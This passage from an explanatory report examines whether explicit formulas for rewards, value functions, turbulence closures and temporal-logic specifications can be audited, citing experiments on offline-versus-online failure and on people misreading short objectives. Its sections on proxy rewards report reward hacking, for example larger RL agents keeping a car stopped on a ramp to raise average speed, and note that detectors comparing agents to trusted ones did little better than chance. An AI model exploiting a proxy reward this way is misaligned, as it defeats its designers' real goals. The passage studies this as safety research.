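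*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing comparison on a smaller problem. Fifty people made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, effort, sender importance and type. In a model with all six pairwise products of these inputs, the products accounted for 61.7% of the measured importance. But across four kinds of model, adding the products changed average accuracy from 59.7% to 59.5%. The products mostly repeated information already in the single inputs, so a high importance score for a product doesn't show that the model needs it.

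A much larger study also counts against strong interactions. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted human judgements of stories, jokes, code, research papers and other texts on 42 tasks. Some of their models used only scores on written criteria, while others also used the text. Letting the criteria interact, or combining them with more flexible models, did not improve predictions. For votes on short stories, the criteria alone reached an AUC of 0.665, and the model that also used the text reached 0.792. Most of that gap came from qualities of the text that the criteria didn't capture, so a more complicated formula over the same criteria would not have closed it.

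### Forms that restrict interactions

If interactions add so little, developers can forbid them. An additive model has the form $h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots$, so a reader can plot each input's effect separately, and each plot holds whatever the other inputs are. How much accuracy this restriction loses depends on what people actually want. For the chatbot reward, with answers spread evenly, the best additive model is the standard form without its product term. It accounts for only 40% of the variation and ranks an answer with only an explanation (true score 1) below an answer with nothing (true score 0).

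Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that restricting a model's form can cause severe errors even when a higher score on any criterion never lowers the overall rating. For example, a linear model that rates a paper with 1 for soundness and 2 for contribution above a paper with 2 and 1 must also rate 3 and 4 above 4 and 3. It therefore can't represent reviewers who care most about contribution in weak papers and about soundness in strong ones. For some preferences, every additive model misorders a fixed share of all pairs, and allowing products of criteria still leaves a large error in the scores.

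These are worst cases. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, Kitch and Shah's more flexible method cut the avoidable part of the error by up to 69% relative to a linear model, but the gain was small compared with the noise in the ratings. Their method assumes only that a higher score on any criterion never lowers the overall rating. An auditor therefore knows the direction of every effect in advance, but gets a fitted table of values instead of a short formula.

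Interaction-transformation expressions are less strict. As *Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm for Symbolic Regression* (2019) defines them, each term applies one function to a product of powers of the inputs, as in

$$3.5\sin(x_1^2x_2) + 5\log(x_2^3/x_1).$$

This restriction rules out nested functions and sums inside a function, such as $\log(x_1 + x_2)$. Nearly half of the 100 physics equations fit the form, and ITEA, which uses it, was among the two most accurate methods in that benchmark. The restriction made formulas longer but not less accurate, with ITEA's median formula twice as long as Operon's. Aldeia found that also limiting the size of the interactions can shorten formulas, sometimes with no loss of accuracy, but describes the results as still "not inherently interpretable".

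For a reward, a more practical compromise may be to start with an additive formula and add a named bonus or penalty for each pair that needs one. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) uses this structure and separates the criteria that interact from those that don't. A reader can then check the non-interacting criteria one at a time and each listed pair together. The chatbot reward already has this form, since it gives 2 points for a full example and 1 for a full explanation, and subtracts 3 if a response has both. Developers can also report how much accuracy each pair adds on new data, so an auditor can judge whether the pair is worth the extra difficulty.

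## When a formula fits the data but fails in use

An auditor who has checked a formula's terms and interactions still doesn't know how a system will behave when it uses the formula. Researchers in the physical sciences therefore test a formula both offline, by comparing its output with stored data, and online, by running it inside the system it is meant to drive. A formula can pass the offline test almost perfectly and fail the online one, as happened in simulations of turbulent fluids.

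### Motions smaller than the grid

A climate model divides the ocean and atmosphere into grid cells, and many eddies are smaller than a cell. The model can't ignore them, because small motions affect large ones. Suppose the current's speed is 1 in half of a cell and 3 in the other half. The model stores only the average, 2, whose square is 4. The equations of fluid flow need the average of the squares, which is 5. A closure is a formula that estimates the missing 1 from the quantities the model does store. If a bar means smoothing over a width $\Delta$, the missing quantity, or flux, is

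$$\tau_{xx} = \overline{u^2} - \bar{u}^2.$$

Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, searched for such a formula. They ran very detailed simulations of two-dimensional turbulence and of a fluid heated from below. They then smoothed the results to imitate a coarse grid, computed the true fluxes, and ran a sparse regression over a library of more than 500 candidate terms. In all three turbulence set-ups and at every grid size, the search returned the same formula:

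$$\tau_{xx} = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \bar{u}}{\partial x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial \bar{u}}{\partial y}\right)^2\right],$$

with matching expressions for the other fluxes. The fitted constants came out at about 1/11 to 1/12. In the heated fluid, which they smoothed in only one direction, the search found the one-direction version of the same formula.

Fluid dynamicists had already derived this formula in the 1970s with a Taylor series. Over a small region, the speed is roughly its average plus its slope times the distance $r$ from the centre. Squaring the speed, averaging over the region and subtracting the square of the average speed leaves the slope squared times the average of $r^2$. That average is $\Delta^2/12$ for a region of width $\Delta$.

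The formula has the qualities that earlier sections found missing elsewhere. It is short, changes little from one dataset to the next, and meets Rowan and Doostan's demanding definition of interpretability, because scientists can derive it from basic principles. It also did very well offline, where its correlation with the true fluxes was about 0.99 in the turbulence set-ups and between 0.80 and 0.98 in the heated fluid.

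Every simulation that used it was unstable. Fine-scale features appeared and grew until the simulation blew up.

Zanna and Bolton had run into the same problem in 2020 with data from ocean simulations. Their search found a closure that closely resembled this formula and performed well offline, according to Jakhar and colleagues, but it was unstable when coupled to a coarse ocean model. Zanna and Bolton got stable runs only by weakening the fluxes the closure predicted.

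### Why the simulations blew up

In a real flow, energy passes between large and small motions in both directions. The rate at any point depends on the fluxes and on how the large-scale flow is stretching and shearing. A few lines of algebra show what the formula implies for this rate in two dimensions. Write $u$ and $v$ for the speeds along $x$ and $y$, and let $a = \partial\bar{u}/\partial x$, $b = \partial\bar{u}/\partial y$ and $c = \partial\bar{v}/\partial x$. The fluid can't be compressed, so $\partial\bar{v}/\partial y = -a$. Apart from the factor $\Delta^2/12$, the formula's fluxes are

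$$\tau_{xx} = a^2 + b^2, \quad \tau_{yy} = a^2 + c^2, \quad \tau_{xy} = a(c - b),$$

and the rate of energy transfer is

$$P = -\left[a\,\tau_{xx} - a\,\tau_{yy} + (b + c)\,\tau_{xy}\right] = -\left[a(b^2 - c^2) + a(c^2 - b^2)\right] = 0.$$

The formula transfers no kinetic energy at any point of any two-dimensional flow. Since the energy transfer $P$ is proportional to the fluxes, all of the true transfer comes from the small part of the fluxes that the formula misses. Missing that part barely lowers the correlation, which is still 0.99.

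Jakhar and colleagues call this only the likely cause of the instability. It can't explain the failures in the heated fluid, where the formula does transfer kinetic energy and mostly gets the pattern right. There, they suspect the formula misplaces the potential energy that flows back from small motions to large ones. In one case, the correlation for that backward flow was only 0.15.

A modeller relying on offline scores would also have chosen the wrong closure. The Smagorinsky model, a standard closure from 1963, treats small eddies as extra friction. Its correlation with the true fluxes is below 0.5, but simulations that use it are stable. They do often lose too much energy.

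The explicit form helped with the diagnosis because the algebra above covers every possible flow. If the closure were a neural network, researchers could measure its energy transfer on any number of sample flows, but it would be much harder to prove anything about the rest. However, Jakhar and colleagues report that a deep network trained on essentially the same error measure did work as a closure. It reached a correlation above 0.95 and ran stably, with accurate energy transfer. They conclude that the error measure may not be the only cause of the failure. A network learns its own building blocks, while their search had to use the ones in the library.

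### The "true" fluxes depend on the smoothing

The "true" fluxes that the search tried to match also depended on the researchers' choice of filter, which is the rule for smoothing the detailed simulation. A Gaussian filter and a simple box average gave nearly the same fluxes. Applying one after the other roughly doubled the fluxes and changed the constant in the formula from 1/12 to 1/6. A filter that removes every wave shorter than a cutoff gave quite different fluxes, and the search then found no usable formula, with correlations below 0.4.

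Jakhar and colleagues point out that this also affects neural closures, because they learn from the same fluxes. Reward formulas have a similar weakness. To fit one, developers must first turn people's judgements into numbers, for example by averaging several raters' scores or taking a majority vote. A formula that matches those numbers closely can still reflect the choice of method as well as the raters' views.

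### What made the closure stable

Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, kept the same kind of search but changed how they chose among its results. Previously they had looked for the point where extra terms stopped improving the match with the fluxes. Now they also required the formula to reproduce the energy transfer in both directions. From a library of 930 terms, the search returned the old formula plus one more term, built from second derivatives:

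$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\frac{\partial\bar{u}_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial\bar{u}_j}{\partial x_k} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\right)^2\frac{\partial^2\bar{u}_i}{\partial x_k\partial x_l}\frac{\partial^2\bar{u}_j}{\partial x_k\partial x_l}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ label directions, and repeated indices are summed. The extra term is the next one in the Taylor series, so someone could have derived it decades ago. Jakhar and colleagues say that nobody had pursued it, partly because it was unclear what was wrong with the old formula and modellers preferred closures that were already stable.

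Simulations with the new formula reproduce the statistics of extreme events, which the friction-like closures miss, but they are stable only if the grid is fine enough to capture more than 80% of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid is spinning. The formula's average energy transfer is only about 62% of the true value. Adding a third term raised this to 78% but did not improve the simulations.

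The improvement came from measuring something that matters when the formula is in use. The researchers knew to measure it because the earlier formula had failed online and they had worked out why.

### Small errors in a value function

Value functions can fail in a similar way. A controller that uses one picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, so only the differences between these sums affect its choice. A small error that varies from state to state can therefore change which action it picks, even though a much larger error that is the same everywhere would not.

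Suppose a heating controller must move the temperature $T$ up or down by 0.1 degrees each minute until it reaches 20. The reward for each minute depends only on the current temperature, so the controller simply picks the next temperature with the higher value. Let the true value be $V = -(T-20)^2$, and compare two approximations:

$$A = -(T-20)^2 - 3, \qquad B = -(T-20)^2 + 0.05\sin\big(5\pi(T-20)\big).$$

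Between 15 and 25 degrees, $A$ is wrong by 3 everywhere and has an $R^2$ of 0.84. $B$ is never wrong by more than 0.05 and has an $R^2$ above 0.9999. At 19.8 degrees, the controller compares these values:

| Next temperature | True value | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.7 | −0.09 | −3.09 | −0.04 |
| 19.9 | −0.01 | −3.01 | −0.06 |

The controller correctly warms the house with $A$, but with $B$ it cools the house to 19.7. It then warms the house back to 19.8, so a house that starts out cold moves back and forth between these two temperatures and never reaches 20. The ripple matters near the target because the true value is almost flat there. It does no harm in a much colder house, where neighbouring values differ by far more than 0.1.

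In *Symbolic Method for Deriving Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, Alibekov, Kubalík and Babuška (2016) describe controllers that, in practice, chatter near the goal or circle it without arriving because of small artefacts in an approximate value function. They warn that a formula fitted by genetic programming can have virtually the same shape as the value function and still produce a completely different, worse policy. The search minimises only average error, so it can leave large errors in small regions that matter a great deal for control.

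Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, measured both error and control performance. Their error measure, the Bellman error, rests on a consistency condition. The value of a state should equal the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value, and the Bellman error is the typical gap between the two. They tried three ways of evolving a value formula, with 30 runs each. On a motor with friction, one of their two genetic-programming programs gave these results:

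| Search method | Median of each run's lowest Bellman error | Runs that found a formula that always reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the Bellman error directly | 0.30 | 11 of 30 |
| Refit after updating the policy | 0.02 | 22 of 30 |
| Refit after updating the values | 2.57 | 30 of 30 |

The method with by far the largest errors was the only one that succeeded every time. In each run, the formula with the lowest error could differ from the one that controlled best, so the table compares methods, not individual formulas.

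The hardest problem Kubalík and colleagues tested was swinging up a double pendulum. Their baseline was a numerical approximation on a grid, not a formula. Its Bellman error was just 0.000008, but it reached the goal from only three of 13 starting positions. They attribute the failures to the coarse grid. They measured the error at sampled states, but the pendulum also passes through states in between. In some runs, their searches found formulas that succeeded from all 13 positions, despite much larger typical errors.

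The gap between fit and performance is therefore not unique to formulas. *Policy derivation methods for critic-only reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* reports that numerical approximations almost always contain artefacts that harm control. Smooth formulas may even help, since they have fewer small bumps for a controller to get stuck on. Kubalík and colleagues evolved a formula that controlled a real single pendulum almost optimally. They describe it as compact, and it has 100 parameters, compared with 122,101 in a deep network used for comparison. But it runs to several lines of nested powers and square roots, and a reader could hardly tell from it which way the motor will push at a given angle.

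### Fitting the choices instead of the values

Alibekov and colleagues responded by changing what the formula has to match. Their search no longer tries to reproduce the values. It works as follows:

1. For each training state, list the next states that the available actions lead to, and use the original value function to find the best one.
2. Score a candidate formula by counting how often it puts the wrong next state on top.
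3. Give mistakes near the goal more weight, in proportion to one over the squared distance.

They report that policies based on these formulas outperformed the standard approach on a pendulum and on a device that moves a steel ball with magnets. The ripple in $B$ would score badly on this test, and the constant error in $A$ would not count.

An auditor has to read such a formula as a ranking of the next states. Its output doesn't estimate future reward, so a score of 10 doesn't mean twice as much reward as a score of 5. The method also requires that the reward not depend directly on the action. The report's original heating formula penalizes energy use, so the method would need changes to handle it unless the state included the energy used.

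*S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a related "objective mismatch" that arises when researchers fit a formula to imitate an existing policy. The search rewards close imitation, but the user wants good performance, and a formula that imitates the policy closely can still make its few mistakes where they hurt performance.

### When can a proxy reward go wrong?

Reward functions raise a harder version of the problem, because training actively looks for behaviour that scores well. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train the system on a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. With $J$ for a policy's expected total reward,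 this means that some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never lower the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the weights of the rooms it cleans. Here are four attempts to shorten the owner's true weights:

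| True weights | Proxy weights | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

In the second row, the proxy scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. In the last row, the proxy favours the attic and bedroom (2 against 1), but the owner values the kitchen alone more (3 against 2.5). The last two rows use the same proxy, "one point per room", which is safe for one owner and unsafe for the other. Reading the formula won't show which owner the robot has. An auditor would have to ask the owner a question such as "Would you rather have the attic and bedroom clean, or just the kitchen?"

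Replacing a smooth reward with a threshold can also fail, even though thresholds are easy to read. Suppose the true hourly reward for a house at temperature $T$ is $-|T-20|$, and the proxy gives 1 point whenever the house is within one degree of 20. A house that stays at 18.5 earns no points, and its true reward averages −1.5. A house that alternates hourly between 19.5 and 15 averages half a point, so the proxy ranks it higher, although its true reward averages −2.75.

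### Why shortening a reward so often fails

The safe proxies in the table are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the equal-weights proxy becomes hackable for the owner whose weights are 1, 1.5 and 2. Always cleaning just the kitchen scores 1 under the proxy and has a true value of 2. Always cleaning the attic, and the bedroom 20% of the time, scores 1.2 under the proxy but has a true value of only 1.3.

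Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. A policy's expected total is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action. If the available policies include every small variation of some policy, two such sums will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same result holds among policies that already score close to the best possible.

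With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist. Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as a proxy that never reverses a ranking, keeps every tie and adds at least one new tie. They also give a test for whether a reward has any simplification other than a constant score:

1. Group together the policies that earn the same true total.
2. In each group, pick one policy and subtract how often it takes each action from the same counts for the others. Let $e$ be the number of independent directions among all these differences.
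3. Let $d$ be the number of independent directions in which the counts vary across the whole list.

A simplification exists exactly when

$$e \le d - 2.$$

For the robot, $d = 3$, because it can vary each room separately. With true weights of 1, 1.5 and 3, every set of rooms has a different total, so there are no ties and $e = 0$. A simplification therefore exists. Weights of 1, 1 and 2 would work, though equal weights would not, as the table showed.

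With true weights of 1, 1 and 1, the robot can swap the attic for the bedroom or for the kitchen without changing the total. This gives $e = 2$, which is more than $d - 2 = 1$, so no simplification exists. The proxy that left out the kitchen was unhackable, but it broke a tie by favouring the attic over the kitchen when the owner has no preference between them. Simplifying in this sense also has little to do with length, since the weights 1, 1 and 2 take as many symbols as 1, 1.5 and 3.

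This is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny or training would never find them. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem also gives no reason to prefer neural rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable and recommend checking the resulting policy before deploying it.

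### More capable agents and misspecified rewards

Experiments can measure how often training finds the bad policies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early set in four simulators: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxies. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one monitored only part of the road. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and also tracked the true reward.

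In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In one traffic case, the true goal included short journeys, but the proxy used average speed instead. Small networks slowed the highway traffic slightly so that a car could merge from a ramp, while larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp.

Suppose, for illustration, that nine cars travel at 100 km/h if nobody merges, and all ten travel at 80 km/h if the tenth car joins them. Merging gives an average speed of 80 km/h. Parking the tenth car raises the average to 90 km/h, but its passengers never arrive. Average speed is about as easy to read as an objective can be, but to see the problem, an auditor would have had to work out which behaviour maximises it on that road, given how many cars are on the highway and how many are on the ramp.

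Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were just bad measures. Most correlated positively with the true reward, yet hacking still occurred, except in the most highly correlated pairs. The correlation was lower in trained agents than at the start of training. Training can weaken a correlation this way, as with the chatbot that learns to pad its answers.

Comparing an agent's behaviour with a trusted agent's was not a reliable safeguard. The researchers tested several detectors that measured how far an agent's actions differed from those of a smaller agent whose results were acceptable. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

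These agents were small networks in simulators, so the counts are weak evidence of how often current systems exploit their rewards. But the sudden drops suggest that online tests can miss faults too. An auditor who trains a small agent on the traffic proxy would see the car merge and might approve the objective. The fault would appear only when developers trained a larger agent on the same formula, so they need to repeat the test whenever they use a more capable agent.

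## Whether people read short objectives correctly

Anyone who does the right calculation can find many of the faults described so far. But in experiments, people often reach the wrong answer, even when the objective is short and they know the notation.

The difficulty depends on what the reader has to work out. Anyone can use the heating formula to calculate the score for an hour at 18 degrees with one kilowatt-hour of energy, which is $-2 - 0.5 = -2.5$. It is much harder to predict that a controller maximising this score will leave the heating off in a draughty house, because the reader has to compare whole policies. An auditor needs to predict behaviour in this way, but many experiments test only whether people can calculate scores. Yu and colleagues tested neither skill in their survey of which formulas people prefer.

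### Predicting the output for one case

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on whether a visible formula helps its users. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

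The two-feature model added \$1,000 for each square foot and \$350,000 for each bathroom. Seeing this short formula made people better than any other group at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, even though they would have done better on typical apartments by copying the model.

People who could see the model's weights were also worse at noticing a mistake. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added \$700,000. People who had a model overestimated the price compared with people who had none, and those who saw the weights corrected the model's error the least. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

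The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, but when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people who saw the weights did about as well as people who didn't.

These participants were members of the public pricing one apartment at a time, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the model. The researchers, whose position was more like an auditor's, saw the large weight on bathrooms and used it to invent an apartment that the model would badly misprice. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The formula therefore helped the researchers find a weak point, even though it hindered the participants. An auditor could copy the third experiment by writing down what score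 a case deserves before looking at the formula.

### Reading rules about time

Some symbolic objectives are rules about behaviour over time. Engineers often write them in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" ($G$) and "eventually" ($F$). For example, a specification for the heating controller might be

$$G_{[0,24]}(T \ge 16)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,24]}(T \ge 20).$$

This objective requires the house to stay at 16 degrees or above for 24 hours and to reach 20 at some point in that time. A controller may follow any plan that meets both requirements.

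Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying how people read this notation after two of them attended a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience spotted it. The study covered two classes of university students who had just learned the notation, with 57 and 11 participants, and 29 researchers with experience of it. These are the shares of wrong answers on two translation tasks:

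| Task | First class | Researchers | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading formulas was much easier than writing them, and Greenman and colleagues conclude that people generally read them well. People did even better when deciding whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. On this task, misconceptions appeared in 64 of the first class's 513 answers and four of the researchers' 116.

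Many people made the same mistakes. "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but half of the first class and nine of the 11 students in the second missed this when translating. Many people also read an "always" ($G$) into formulas that lacked one. Without a $G$ in front, the rule "if the house is below 16 degrees, the heater is on" applies only at the first moment, so a controller can satisfy it then and later let the house freeze. An auditor who reads in the missing $G$ will approve a safety rule that hardly constrains anything.

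These error rates are probably higher than those for a typical formula, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round. Still, the formulas were very short, and some of the people who misread them work with temporal logic professionally.

### Checking everything a rule permits

An auditor who has translated a specification correctly must still decide whether it's good enough. The heating specification permits a day when the house is at 20 degrees all evening, but also a day when it reaches 20 for one minute at four in the morning and stays at 16 for the rest. If the family wants a warm evening, the second day is enough to reject the specification. Finding only good days wouldn't be enough to approve it, because it could still permit a bad one.

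Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this kind of judgement on 62 adults, most of them from the general public and some from research groups that use formal logic. Participants saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents, who never moved. Each participant judged 30 specifications for the blue team's plans, drawn at random from a pool of 60, and chose one of three answers:

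- every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- no plan can satisfy it;
- some plans satisfy it but lose.

Participants averaged 45% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, by a large margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is a bad habit for an auditor because it leads them to approve dangerous specifications.

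Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who said they knew formal methods scored somewhat higher on average, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Neither the length of a specification nor its format significantly affected accuracy. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and participants saw them as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People liked the English version best but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. The result for length is weaker, because there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on longer specifications and the range was too narrow to show how people would do with five symbols or 500.

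Siu and colleagues also searched a database for papers that discuss temporal logic together with interpretability. Of the 25 that claimed specifications were interpretable, three cited social science to support this, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. A single database search can't cover the whole field, but it shows that researchers in this area have often assumed readability without testing it.

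### Does more effort help?

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgements by making them work through examples. They gave 55 participants a similar game and ten longer specifications, with 43 to 97 symbols. This time the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". A control group just answered. Two other groups had to draw three winning plans on the grid before answering "valid", or one losing plan before answering "invalid". One of these groups also had software that rejected any plan that broke the specification.

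| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with software checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but far too low for approving a safety rule. This figure is not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier experiment, which had three possible answers instead of two. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications this time, so the tendency to approve bad specifications did not clearly recur. Length again had no significant effect.

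The plans people drew explain part of the result. In the group without software checks, 34% of the plans broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When the specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it than people who correctly rejected it. Those who approved it had found real winning plans and took them as evidence that the specification was valid. Some people who correctly rejected a specification did so because of a losing plan that it actually ruled out.

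One participant with a better method first imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and, if it couldn't, then checked whether it would reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than the public or logicians, but nobody has tested this. Their study lasted one session, so it can't rule out that longer training would help.

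### Four numbers that experts got wrong

A specification permits any plan that satisfies it, but a reward function makes a system look for the plan with the highest total. To understand the heating formula, a reader has to predict which plan that will be, which is harder. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied this kind of prediction in 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students.

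The task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should be hungry on as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty and must then return to the water. Each expert had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward of just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

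The true objective is easy to write in this form, with 1 for each state without hunger and 0 for the others. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent. 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, where 83% of the experts succeeded, but failed when the two were in opposite corners.

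The main cause was that experts judged each state separately. One of them reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. This led to the following reward:

| State | Expert's reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

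The numbers may look reasonable one at a time, but the agent maximises their sum. Suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid. An agent with good luck walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, becomes thirsty and walks back. Ignoring discounting and the moment when thirst sets in, the 28 steps earn

$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 + 9 \times (-1) = 3.7.$$

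An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry throughout, but it earns

$$28 \times 0.3 = 8.4.$$

Under the expert's reward, the agent therefore scores higher by starving beside the water than by making the trip to the food, although the true objective gives the trip 10 points and staying put none. The agent would have to eat for 17 steps before the trip scored higher, and it usually gets thirsty sooner. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking indefinitely.

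At some point in the session, 83% of the experts ranked states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. Another expert explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect points at the water, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 points for that state. That reward failed when the food and water were far apart.

The experts in this experiment were writing rewards, and an auditor reading someone else's might be more suspicious. The experiment also covered only one small task, and the bonus went to the experts whose agents performed best in training, which gave them a reason to favour rewards that are quick to learn from. But an auditor could easily make the same error, because the obvious way to read the four numbers is to judge them one by one. An auditor can avoid it by writing down two or three complete courses of action,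 including a lazy one, and adding up the reward for each.

### The same reward under different training

Someone who works out the best policy under a reward may still be wrong about what training will produce. Booth and colleagues took a set of four-number rewards for the same task, removed only the obviously wrong ones, and compared the remaining 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again.

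The correlation between the rankings of the rewards was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward that did very badly with a discount factor of 0.99 did about four to 20 times better with 0.8.

Some of this is not surprising, because a different discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the house with three states, and many of the 5,196 rewards may not have encoded the task. A second comparison avoids most of that problem. It used 107 rewards the experts had written that encoded the task at least in easy layouts, and it changed the whole learning algorithm. The correlations were still only between −0.08 and 0.25.

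The experts' own choices show the same sensitivity. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning they had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "clearly better" was quite low, at an average of four more steps without hunger per 200-step run, but some gaps were much larger. One expert's discarded reward gave about 28 such steps per run with a standard algorithm, while the submitted one gave 0.2.

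An auditor should therefore ask which algorithm and settings the developers will use, and treat a prediction from the formula alone as a prediction about an ideal maximiser. That prediction still matters, because larger networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments found the bad policies that smaller ones missed.

### Explaining a reward to its users

An explanation might help people who struggle to work out what behaviour a reward will produce. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared several kinds of explanation. When rewards had more features, participants understood them less well and found them more work. Showing participants the reward directly was effective however many features it had, which supports the case for explicit formulas. But complete or nearly complete information increased their workload.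 For complicated rewards, explanations that grouped details into broader ideas were less tiring, and only direct information improved understanding more.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's. Some captured whether the person has the right features and weights, and the others whether the person would choose the same behaviour. Someone can know the weights and still misjudge the behaviour. Booth and colleagues' experts knew all four numbers in the reward exactly, since they had written them, but most were wrong about the best policy in at least one layout.

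Another advantage of named inputs is that people can talk about them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) worked with a robot that learns a weighted sum of named features from human demonstrations. A person teaching it to carry a coffee cup might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't thinking about it. When the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, people gave more useful demonstrations than when they had no guidance or only watched it move. People can often only watch behaviour when the objective is neural, so this is some evidence in favour of explicit objectives. However, the participants were teaching a robot, not looking for a fault in a finished reward.

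### The missing comparison

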